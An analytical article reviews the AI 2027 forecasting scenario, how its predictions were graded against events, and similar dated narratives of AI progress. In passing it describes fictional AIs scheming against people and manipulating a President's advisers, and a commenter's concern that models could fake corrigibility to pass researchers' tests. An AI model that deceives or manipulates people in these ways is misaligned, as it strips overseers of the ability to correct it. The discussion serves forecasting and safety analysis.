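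Both endings include chances to change course after the vote. In November of the race ending, evidence of misalignment frightens China's leader, who offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. Most of the American public supports talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he agrees. Humans still have a plausible chance of keeping control at that point, so a treaty could have led to a third ending. In the slowdown ending, the two governments could also have made a deal in December 2027 or February 2028, before either had superintelligence.

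*AI 2027* could have corrected most of these impressions with a sentence beside each ending giving its rough odds. It could also have included more endings, like the same team's later *AI 2040*, which splits five ways in 2029.

### Moving the split

The team explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to start their own from wherever they thought the story first went wrong. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The page also links to a branch by David Abecassis, who had given the team ideas and feedback early in the project.

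Splitting the story in a different month would change which decision appears to matter most. With a split in August 2027, the story would depend on diplomacy. China wants an arms control treaty that month, the United States isn't interested, and the AI in use, Agent-3, is misaligned but not yet plotting against anyone. People would have more time and a less dangerous opponent. With a split in November, the crucial decision would be whether the President accepts China's offer, after Agent-5 has begun to manipulate the people around him. AI 2027 splits at the October vote, which makes the future seem to depend on how one company and its overseers handle a safety warning. That is a reasonable choice for a story about alignment, but someone who worries more about war or dictatorship might well have chosen another month.

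The AI Futures Project later explored a different path in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In that story, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only one month behind it going into 2027. The story also departs from the slowdown ending's assumption that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down once it learns that the model is misaligned.

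## The numbers in AI 2027 checked against events

The chapters of *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026 contain dozens of figures that people can already check, though nobody can tell yet whether either ending will come close to what happens. Lifland told Filan that being this specific was a trade-off, because a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to work with, even if it's unlikely on its own. The introduction also says that concrete predictions, along with public disagreement from critics, make it possible to find out years later who was right.

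Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the numbers to update their own forecasts. They first check whether events are roughly following the story. If so, they estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story, and speed up or slow down their forecast to match. This wouldn't work if AI were developing in a quite different way, because it wouldn't mean much to say that it was moving at 65% of the story's speed.

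The table compares the main figures with the evidence up to early October 2026. A *run rate*, or annualised revenue, is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example the latest month multiplied by 12.

| Figure in the story | Date in the story | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Mid-2025 | 74.5% by the authors' count |
| Training runs of 10²⁷ operations, then 4×10²⁷ | Late 2025 and early 2026 | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025 |
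| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Run rate of $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Revenue of $35 billion for the year, run rate of $55 billion | 2026, end of 2026 | On track or ahead, if press reports are right |
| Valuation of $2.5 trillion | 2026 | Behind |
| AI makes progress in algorithms 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Disputed |
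| $1 trillion of AI capital worldwide, $200 billion of it OpenBrain's | 2026 | Depends on what the figure means |
| 38 gigawatts of AI power worldwide, 6 for OpenBrain | 2026 | Outsiders can only estimate it |
| 80% time horizon of years | March 2027 | About three hours in May 2026 |

### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 chapters against events through the end of that year. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a *pace*, where 100% means reality moved as fast as the story and 50% means half as fast.

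The simplest way to calculate a pace is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the story starts from 72% and reaches 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best real score the authors counted was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points. The pace was therefore 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 19%.

How bad that result looks depends on which score the grader uses. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave the same model 80% in August, presumably from a test that let it make several attempts at each problem and submit the best. With that score, the gain is eight points and the pace is 62%. The essay also noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September, and called this "remarkably close" to the prediction. Readers had already argued about this under wingspan's post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), where one wanted to count an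 80.2% score that Anthropic had obtained with parallel attempts. AI 2027 didn't specify how many attempts a model could have.

The team's forecast of 85% was similar to others from the time. Another of wingspan's readers drew a line through the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models, which had gained about 3.5 points a month, and got 83% for the end of August. Participants in a separate forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

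Lifland and Kokotajlo combined their results into an overall pace of roughly 65%, near the top of a range of 58% to 66% from different ways of averaging. They first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and then averaged the categories. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category because they are more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with computing power than about how much of it companies will have. That's a good reason, and the choice wasn't self-serving, since it made their own forecast look worse.

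The estimated speedup of AI research pulled the average down the most. The team wrote the scenario before METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo later concluded that they had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. They think the speedup grew substantially during 2025, but measured from the original starting point it had hardly changed. In the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, one of them said this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade is a fair measure of how far events are behind the scenario, but it is misleading about the pace of change.

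Time horizons have the opposite problem, because one measurement can get two grades. The 80% horizon was moving at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the team had drawn by mistake and shared at the time. The corrected trajectory is what the model actually predicted, but anyone who had saved the original graph to check later would reasonably have used the 66% figure.

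### From a pace to a delay

The story's superhuman coder, Agent-3, arrives in March 2027, 23 months after the team published the scenario. If events moved at 65% of the story's pace, those 23 months would take 23 ÷ 0.65 = 35.4 months, and Agent-3 would arrive in March 2028, about a year late. The same calculation works for other paces and for superintelligence, which arrives in the story in December 2027.

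| Pace | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 75% | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 90% | May 2027 | March 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's own conversion puts the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their end date matches the table, but their start date is about three months earlier. They describe the takeoff as happening over the course of 2027, so they probably counted from January instead of March. January is 21 months into the story, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives a start date of December 2027.

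They also expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this with their newer model, they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. This later range is the better forecast, because applying a fixed percentage means assuming that progress will lag behind the story by the same proportion in every later month as it did in 2025. AI gives researchers only modest help in the first nine months of the story but does most of the research by the summer of 2027, so a pace measured in 2025 is very little help in predicting how fast research would go by then.

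### Why 65% became 75%

By August 2026 the figure had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's speed, depending on which measures one includes and how one averages them. Kokotajlo used about 75%.

The authors had also changed what they tested. They dropped old predictions, in particular the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power. They split the research speedup into one figure for public models and another for internal ones. They left out DeepCent's computing budget because they had too little data on its real counterparts.

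Dropping SWE-bench removed one of the worst results, while dropping the computing figures removed several fairly good ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from faster progress. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75% in February, and that change in averaging method shifts the result by at least as much as the ten-point increase.

AI 2027's biggest error in the August grading was its forecast of a survey measure of how much AI was on the public's mind. Its authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. In the discussion under the update, one of them, or someone writing as one, suggested that perhaps they should have left the category out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is true, and leaving it out would have raised the pace again. A reader called this fair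 but said he trusted the survey more than the authors' impressions, because they mostly meet people who are interested in AI. He was right to prefer the survey, at least until they name a better measure.

At a pace of 75%, the table above puts the superhuman coder in October 2027, but the authors' update gives mid-2027. The dates differ mostly because the update converts the date of a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to reach. For a pace of 60%, the update gives early 2028. Working backwards from both of the update's dates puts the Automated Coder around December 2026 in the story, three months before Agent-3.

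### Revenue, valuation and capital

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026 and a run rate of $55 billion by the end of that year. The two figures are easy to confuse, but they are consistent. If a run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from *a* to *b* over a year, that year's revenue is (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*). Growth from the story's $18 billion to $55 billion gives about $33 billion, close to the $35 billion figure.

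OpenAI started 2026 with a run rate of about $20 billion. The Business Times reported in August that it had passed $40 billion, and Axios reported in late September, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. If the run rate grew steadily to $40 billion by mid-August and then stayed there, OpenAI would take in about $33 billion in 2026. If the Axios report is right and the run rate stays at $70 billion, the total would be about $42 billion. Either way, the forecast of $35 billion looks good. A source also told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which would put it above the story's year-end figure five months early. These figures are leaks about private companies, and no outsider has audited them.

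Valuation has lagged further behind. In the story, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, but Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo consider revenue a decent indicator of the value that AI provides, but some readers of the AI Futures Project blog trusted it least of all the measures. One pointed out that revenue can keep rising because more companies try AI, or because of how suppliers finance the deals, even if the models don't improve. Another said that close competition could hold revenue down while abilities improve quickly. Revenue is therefore a good check on the story's economics but weak evidence that a superhuman coder is near.

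AI 2027 lists $1 trillion under "Global AI Capex", which usually means what companies spend in a year, but the line below defines it as the cost of owning the computing hardware in use. For OpenBrain, the same panel lists $200 billion of capital and $40 billion in annual computing costs. That would fit hardware paid off over five years, so the $200 billion is probably a total rather than one year's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so the prediction would look close if the $1 trillion were annual spending. Checking it as a total would require an estimate of how much AI hardware was already running.

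### How much AI speeds up research

By the end of 2026 in the story, AI lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.9 times as fast as it could without AI. Most of the available evidence is about how much faster programmers write code, not how much faster research progresses. A programmer who codes twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, so research speeds up by much less than a factor of two.

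Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding also vary widely. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of four times, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought these figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 times for research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo settled on two times for coding.

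If Kokotajlo is right about coding, AI was speeding up research as a whole by a factor of less than two in August, and the speedup had probably not come close to the story's 1.9. If Anthropic's staff are right, it could have been close to that figure. Employees of a company that sells coding tools have reasons to overestimate them. But as the August update points out, their bias would have to be growing quickly to explain the whole increase from 1.25 to 4. The trend in the survey is therefore better evidence than its level.

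### A time horizon of years

The story's date for Agent-3 relies on an 80% time horizon of years by March 2027. As of May 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about three hours.

Going from three hours to two working years, or 4,000 hours, takes a little over ten doublings, which is about one a month from May 2026 to March 2027. In 2026, Kokotajlo estimated one doubling every four months, which would give about 17 hours in March 2027.

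This looks likely to become a large miss, even though time horizons at the end of 2025 were slightly ahead of the central trajectory of the team's model. Each doubling on that trajectory is shorter than the last, but this makes little difference over the first few doublings. The good grade for 2025 therefore wasn't a test of the shortening, which is the part of the forecast that matters most.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave two yardsticks for the end of 2026 that differ too much to settle what would count as on pace. A central trajectory from the 2025 model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a trajectory they made by hand for their newer model gives about a year. A confused reader asked which of the two was the prediction. Even the shorter horizon requires more than five doublings between May and December.

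AI models could also become too capable for existing tests to check the forecast. METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks don't suit models that capable, and companies have released stronger models since May. A test made of much shorter tasks couldn't confirm that an AI can do tasks that take a person years.

### Moving tests and a company that doesn't exist

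Benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests that models mastered within months, although designers meant them to stay difficult for years. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, so Lifland and Kokotajlo had to adjust their calculation. Forecasters in 2025 also couldn't predict scores on tests that didn't exist yet.

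Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some of them think benchmarks measure little that matters. Those people would have seen little support for the rest of AI 2027's story even if its SWE-bench forecast had been exactly right.

Because OpenBrain is fictional, graders also have to decide which real company to compare it with. The authors used OpenAI for revenue and valuation and Anthropic for SWE-bench. Each choice is sensible, since OpenBrain is supposed to be the leader, but the predictions are easier to meet when no single company has to match all of them. The authors also conceded that the top American companies were at most two months apart, instead of the three to nine months in the story. One reader asked how they could grade their claim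 about the leader's advantage without naming the leader.

The story says companies' models are "frequently updated" in late 2025. The same reader thought this meant retraining every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that this kind of constant learning only comes in early 2027. Another reader noticed that Agent-1 has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month on the team's own graph. No real model was near that, yet the team had graded most of the descriptions of Agent-1 as accurate. This is a good objection, because a sentence like "Agent-1 is a good hacker" can match a real model much less capable than Agent-1.

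The authors judged some of their own predictions harshly. They had claimed that the most extreme incidents would stop, and they counted an outburst in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, although users had partly provoked it and a footnote in the scenario excluded such cases. In August they judged the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss" because China hadn't merged its AI projects and the leading companies' security was worse than in the story. They were more generous about biological weapons, counting new safety measures at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that AI abilities were on track. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had only said it couldn't rule out the danger.

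The plot of AI 2027 depends more on whether the models are aligned than on any benchmark, but the story's claims about alignment have no numbers. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's work observed that one can't grade whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

### Gradings by other people

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions and is the most systematic check by an outsider. AI agents collect the evidence, and the author, who works on AI in Hamburg, approves each change of status. In April 2026, 14 predictions were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The author reports that 27 of 53, or 51%, were at least on track. Leaving out the "emerging" and untestable predictions would give 27 of 31, or 87%. But the author also writes that most of the predictions about AI's abilities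 are running behind, which is hard to reconcile with only four being classed as behind. Some of the late ones are presumably classed as "emerging".

The tracker claims that the risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in early 2026. The tracker compares it with Agent-2 and counts the event as about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) quotes a different passage for the same event, set in late 2025, in which Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late. Both passages fit reasonably well, so this event can't show whether the risks are arriving before the abilities.

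FutureSearch contributed forecasts to the original project and was its most cautious participant. The FutureSearch author admits that a story is hard to evaluate because he can't measure how many details were right or how close they came. Some of his matches between the story and real events are loose. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the designation. Both involve a government that distrusts people who worry about safety, but nobody reading the story in 2025 would have predicted the second event from the first. He also notes that little seemed to have happened in China, which has a major part in the plot. After weighing the evidence, he moved his forecast for superhuman coders by only one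 year, from 2032 to 2031.

Neither check is fully independent, because the tracker adjusts its grades based partly on the authors' own grades. The AI Futures Project has not published a new grading since August.

### Bets and bounties

The AI Futures Project offers bounties, from $100 for finding an error to $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also invites critics who disagree with a particular forecast to propose a bet.

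The team offers bounties for finding bugs in the timelines code, which takes skill but no view about the future, and for arguments that persuade it to change a forecast. In both cases the team decides whether to pay. A bet is a tougher test because both sides have to agree in advance on how to score it. A bet on SWE-bench would have had to specify the number of attempts, which would have prevented the argument over 74.5% and 80%.

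Some sceptics have published predictions without betting on them. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blogger who thought AI 2027 was "way off" predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Many people would call that scary, but the blogger could disagree, and "meaningfully" is just as open to interpretation. To bet on these predictions, both sides would have had to replace such words with something they could measure.

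Betting works best for the early chapters. Someone who expects AI to kill almost everyone in 2030 couldn't collect on a winning bet, so the two sides would have to bet on revenue, benchmarks or time horizons in earlier years, and they may not disagree much about those.

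## Dated narratives by other authors

Other people were already writing dated futures of AI when *AI 2027* came out. When Alexander announced it on Astral Codex Ten, he named two predecessors, Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) and Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. A podcast interview with Clymer, The Trajectory's *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, introduces him as a safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR.

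*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), which appeared three days after the launch, describes a world in which AI progress runs into trouble. The Centre for Future Generations published its five scenarios later in the year. In November, romeo (2025) posted *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which was written in three days and describes a slower path.

| Date | Author | What the work covers |
|---|---|---|
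| Early 2025 | Laine | One history of 2025 to 2040, in three parts |
| Early 2025 | Clymer | One AI takeover, in two years |
| 6 April 2025 | Yitz | Shocks that delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s |
| 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios with two endings each, the longest running to 2032 |
| 6 November 2025 | romeo | One takeoff, in 2032 |

Agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors were not working in isolation. The Centre lists the 2021 essay as a model for its own work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts it consulted. It also joined a study group in which researchers criticised each other's scenarios. The author who signs as romeo may well be Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute supplement for *AI 2027*.

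### Laine's history of 2025 to 2040

Laine's three parts cover 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040. The increasing length fits Laine's view that society will take decades to absorb what AI can do. *AI 2027* moves in shorter steps as AI speeds up, eventually covering a month at a time. This fits the view of Kokotajlo's team that the important decisions will fall within a few months of one year.

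Within each part, Laine goes through the years by subject. He follows programming from 2023 to 2027, for example, then goes back to 2025 for business strategy, and again for mathematics, alignment and governments. This order makes it easy to see how one development leads to another. AI makes software nearly free to write, so amateurs clone famous products, the big technology companies sue them, prices fall, and by late 2026 investors are bored with software and the market drops. But the order also makes it harder to check that events at a given date are consistent. OpenAI releases a model called o7 in 2027, but Laine is still comparing its rivals with o6 at the start of 2028.

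The narrator writes somewhat like a historian, but in the present tense. He describes companies and governments and follows no characters. He knows about private events but is unsure of some details, saying that America "probably has the upper hand" in a hidden cyber conflict with China. He also jokes, twice responding to major news with "Everyone has Opinions."

Unlike the *AI 2027* team, Laine uses real company names, so his graders don't have to decide which real company to compare with a fictional one like OpenBrain. He gives each company a strategy that follows from its finances and culture. Anthropic keeps its largest model to itself and tries to use it to build better ones. OpenAI sells to consumers, and Google lets DeepMind attempt major scientific projects while the rest of the company drifts. One reader gave Laine extra credit for describing many powerful actors instead of "one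 model to rule them all". Kokotajlo's team later found that the top American companies were at most two months apart, which supports that choice.

The government in Laine's story also behaves differently from the one in *AI 2027*. In late 2027, Anthropic's leaders meet Donald Trump and other officials to show them Claude Epic, a model the leaders believe is AGI. The officials can't see why it matters so much, because they have already heard Silicon Valley call the coding boom "the singularity", the models have long been too clever for most people to tell apart, and OpenAI and Google are telling them something else. In *AI 2027*, the White House reacts to one alarming message from a single company. Laine's version seems at least as believable for a government that hears from several companies at once.

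Laine published no supplements and mostly states his figures without deriving them. In his story, for example, a simple app costs a few dollars to make by 2027, and a complicated piece of software costs between $100 and $10,000. Huawei's chips are 12 to 16 months behind Nvidia's. Anthropic estimates that AI makes its staff 25% more productive in 2025 and 60% more productive by mid-2026. Readers can still check some of these figures against events. Anthropic's staff did report an average speedup of 25% in autumn 2025. By April 2026 they were reporting a fourfold speedup, far above Laine's figure even if they were exaggerating a good deal.

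The introduction presents the story as a description of how the future might go "if current trends in AI continue". Laine says he made it extremely specific to avoid banal generalities, but he attaches no probability to it.

### What readers made of it

Laine thanked four people for comments, while more than 100 people commented on *AI 2027* in its largest round of review. Much of the testing of Laine's story therefore happened publicly, after he posted it.

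The most important objection concerned *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct or retrain it. In the story, researchers get promising results by early 2026, and by 2027 they know how to train a model that will accept having its goals changed. A commenter pointed out that models may soon recognise the tests researchers use for this, so a technique that produces good test results might do nothing about a model that is only pretending to be corrigible. Another commenter wondered whether the passage amounted to "handwavily saying 'and here, corrigibility is solved'", and the first agreed that it did.

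The plot depends heavily on those few sentences. By the early 2030s, people in the story trust AI systems with almost all intellectual work, and it would probably end very differently if the systems were only pretending to accept correction. *AI 2027* relies on similar luck in its slowdown ending, but states that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic.

Another reader worked through Laine's claim that AI would solve most computer security problems by default. The reader supposed that the world's software has a million flaws, each of which takes one advanced chip ten minutes to find and fix. With 100,000 chips, the job would take 100 minutes. But somebody would then have to approve the repairs and install them on bank mainframes, phones and embedded devices, and many owners would not let an AI do this unsupervised. Laine had conceded that old code would become easier to attack, but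 he expected new code to be safer. In the reader's example, most of the delay comes from people, so safer new code might not help for years.

In Laine's story, Google DeepMind and a group of physicists unify general relativity and quantum mechanics in 2028. A reader objected that there are already plenty of candidate theories but no data to choose between them, because the relevant energies are far beyond any foreseeable experiment. Laine conceded that he was no expert, but noted that his AI produces only a mathematical framework, which still needs expensive experiments to settle the details. The reader wasn't satisfied, because "expensive" suggests a machine several times more powerful, while the real gap is many orders of magnitude.

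### The Centre chose the outcomes first

Unlike Kokotajlo, the Centre for Future Generations chose which kinds of world to describe before writing its stories. To choose them, it reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions and sorted through the combinations of answers.

To get down to nine questions, the team removed factors that it considered too far up or down the chain of causes. It dropped job losses because they depend on how capable AI agents are, and a Chinese move against Taiwan because it matters mainly through its effects on other factors, such as the chance of an arms race. The nine questions define the sort of world each scenario has to reach, and some of the rejected factors later returned in the plots to help explain how that world comes about. An invasion of Taiwan disrupts the world's chip supply in the ending called "Hot War", and a shortage of good training data, another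 rejected factor, helps to stall progress in the scenario called "Plateau".

The team checked the combinations in pairs and triplets, which is easier than judging 512 whole worlds, and it explains four of the rules that it used:

- Without automated AI research, there is no all-out race between the US and China.
- Without automated AI research, it matters less whether anyone has solved alignment, so the team dropped the unsolved version.
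- Without a global treaty, one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is less than a year.
- Powerful open models come only with large-scale misuse.

Applied literally, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team narrowed these to about ten stories, mostly by discussing which ones would matter to policymakers, and the Centre is open about this reliance on judgement. The rules can also exclude more than they seem to. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, America's lead over China would be less than a year, so the third rule excludes that future unless there is a treaty.

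The team then drafted each story year by year. Scenarios that began alike shared the same text until an event separated them. Each scenario opens with a list of its assumptions. In the Centre's Plateau scenario, the assumptions are that larger models bring diminishing returns, agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and funding runs out. Readers who disagree with an assumption therefore know in advance which part of the story to doubt.

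Plateau splits into two endings in 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, trains a model with five times more computing power than any public model before it. In the first ending, the result is disappointing. AI stocks collapse, investors pull back, and by 2029 people have AI that is cheap, modest and fairly useful. In the second, the model works. A rival, OmniAI, releases a similar one for anyone to download, and in December 2027 somebody removes its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, until governments ban the open release of large models.

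Which of these endings happens depends on whether a piece of engineering works, not on a decision by an official or executive. In *AI 2027* it depends on a vote. The Centre's version suits its purpose, because a government can't choose how a training run turns out but can ask whether its policies would work either way, though this version is less useful to someone who wants to know which decision matters most.

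Reviewers also influenced the endings. The team had first assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought the powers would more likely settle into a long standoff. The team wrote one ending for each view instead of predicting which would happen.

The Centre's team wrote its stories first, then used them to estimate the largest training run of each year and how far AI has automated research. Training runs start out growing by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in the fastest scenario. For an upper limit, the team usually relied on the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, in which the leading company's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4. That forecast helped shape the plot of *AI 2027*, whereas the Centre's numbers illustrate a plot already written. The Centre advises readers to compare the curves with each other rather than rely on any single point.

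### When AI takes over AI research

All of these works have to deal with the question of when AI will do most of the work of improving AI.

| Work | When AI can do most AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | March to August 2027 | Superintelligence in December 2027 |
| Laine | Almost in 2027, and better than people in some respects in 2028 | Faster research, but gradual change in the wider world |
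| Centre, "Take-off" | Around 2028 | Superintelligence, then either a good ending or loss of control |
| Centre, "Plateau" | Not by 2029 | Useful but limited tools, or a wave of cybercrime |
| Yitz | Delayed by shocks | The intelligence explosion slips into the 2030s |

The Centre's dates are the hardest to interpret because it uses two definitions of automated AI research. To sort scenarios, it counts research as automated when AI could make the whole process at least three times as fast. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 does roughly this in January 2027. For its graphs, the Centre used scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and the team treats a score of about 1.7 as a sign of fully autonomous research. Lifland and Jurkovic thought an AI with a top score would still be years of ordinary progress away from replacing an engineer. If they are right,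 the Take-off scenario reaches full automation too soon.

Laine agrees with *AI 2027* about the date to within about a year, but the two stories end very differently. In Laine's story, Claude Epic is almost a complete AI researcher in 2027. In 2028 its successors are far better than people at any short task, but they have to wait for experiments that use a lot of computing power, and they are not much better than people at *research taste*, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. People still make the strategic decisions in the early 2030s.

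A commenter who did their own calculations expected superintelligence less than a year after AI reaches the level it has in Laine's story in 2027 or 2028. They also asked why AI in 2031 would still be unable to carry out long plans, since humans learn to do this in one lifetime and companies would have had years to work out how to teach it. This question is difficult for the story because its plot depends on AI excelling at nearly everything else for several years without learning this skill.

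Laine denied that progress slows down in his scenario. He wrote that AI systems keep improving each other at unprecedented speed, but experiments are expensive and little else is still limited by a lack of intelligence, so people stop noticing the improvement.

The commenter's reply was about how fast factories could multiply. Toward the end of Laine's story, robotic industry on Mars is on course to cover the planet by 2055. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles, so one square mile of self-building factories would have to double about 26 times to cover it. The commenter thought technology slightly better than today's could allow one doubling a year, which would take 26 years. Algae can double in a week or less, and at one doubling a week the same growth takes six months. The commenter expected superhuman AI to invent industry closer to algae. Laine and this critic disagree much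 less about when AI automates research than about how much a far cleverer AI could speed up everything else. Nobody can test the size of that speedup yet, and a reader who compares only the dates in these stories would miss the disagreement.

### What the $2,500 offer produced

When the AI Futures Project launched *AI 2027*, it promised $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative. It gave three existing works as examples of what would have qualified: Laine's history, Clymer's story and *AI and Leviathan*.

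A few weeks later, the *AI 2027* website had received almost a million visitors, and the team presented one alternative scenario, by Yitz. David Abecassis's branch doesn't really count as a response, because he had advised the team from early on. In Yitz's version, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all slow the growth of computing power. The team was delighted that someone had built on its story, but didn't say whether Yitz would get the money.

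It replied that such shocks were one reason its median dates were later than those in its story. As in Lifland's example of rare monthly events, each shock is unlikely, but at least one is likely. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance of all three, as in Yitz's story, is under 3%, though in reality it would be higher because a war over Taiwan would probably crash the market too. A story with exactly one of the shocks might have been the most useful alternative, but neither side had written one.

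The team's invitation to bet attracted more people, although it had confirmed only two bets by then. In one, Jan Kulveit, who had played the AIs in the game that Mowshowitz described, bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. He wins $100 if he is right as of April 2028 and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the team comes out ahead on average if *AI 2027* has more than a one in nine chance of being at least as accurate. The writer of the team's post thought that even these odds were "basically giving money away to Jan".

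The size of the task may explain why so few people wrote a whole alternative. *AI 2027* took several people more than half a year. romeo published a scenario after three days' work, partly to make doing so seem normal, and warned that it was neither well researched nor well written and that its endings were weak. romeo still found the exercise worthwhile because it prompted research into details, some of which no longer seemed right by the time of publication.

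Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes two worlds of 2035. In one, people build AI as a set of tools, and in the other they favour decentralised and defensive technology. The institute, which promotes hopeful uses of technology, called neither a prediction, but it had the forecasting site Metaculus open questions on the main milestones and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments. A reader who doubts one event can dispute it without writing another fifteen years of history around it.

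## AI 2040, a dated narrative written to test a policy

In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team published another long scenario, this one about what governments should do. In the announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the team says it named the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, though one the team finds plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

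Thomas Larsen started AI 2040 and had the final say on its content. He wrote it with Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the 90-page scenario and its supplements for clients of a Japanese AI consultancy. Hamamoto wrote this guide with help from AI and has already corrected several mistakes in it, so some of its figures may still be wrong.

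Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". This makes the story a weaker test of the policy, but the team thinks many plans fail even when the government follows them.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team calls its test *scenario scrutiny*. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops making sense. In its post on the method, AI Futures Project describes six weaknesses the test can expose.

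| Weakness | Example | What the writer discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights | "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" | The proposal may contain nothing beyond approval of democracy |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AI can also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do after winning |
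| Optimistic assumptions | A safety treaty between countries that are racing | The countries still have reasons to cheat |
| Inconsistencies | A pause that nobody has the tools to check | Something has to happen earlier in the story |
| Missing what matters | Making AI companies liable for harm | The law hardly affects the decision about Agent-4 |

The post illustrates the third weakness with a question from the writer Gwern. Suppose America gets AGI first, China's leader declares an emergency, and China needs a year to catch up. What does America do during that year? It could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy its economic growth. "Win the race" doesn't specify which, so a writer narrating those twelve months has to decide.

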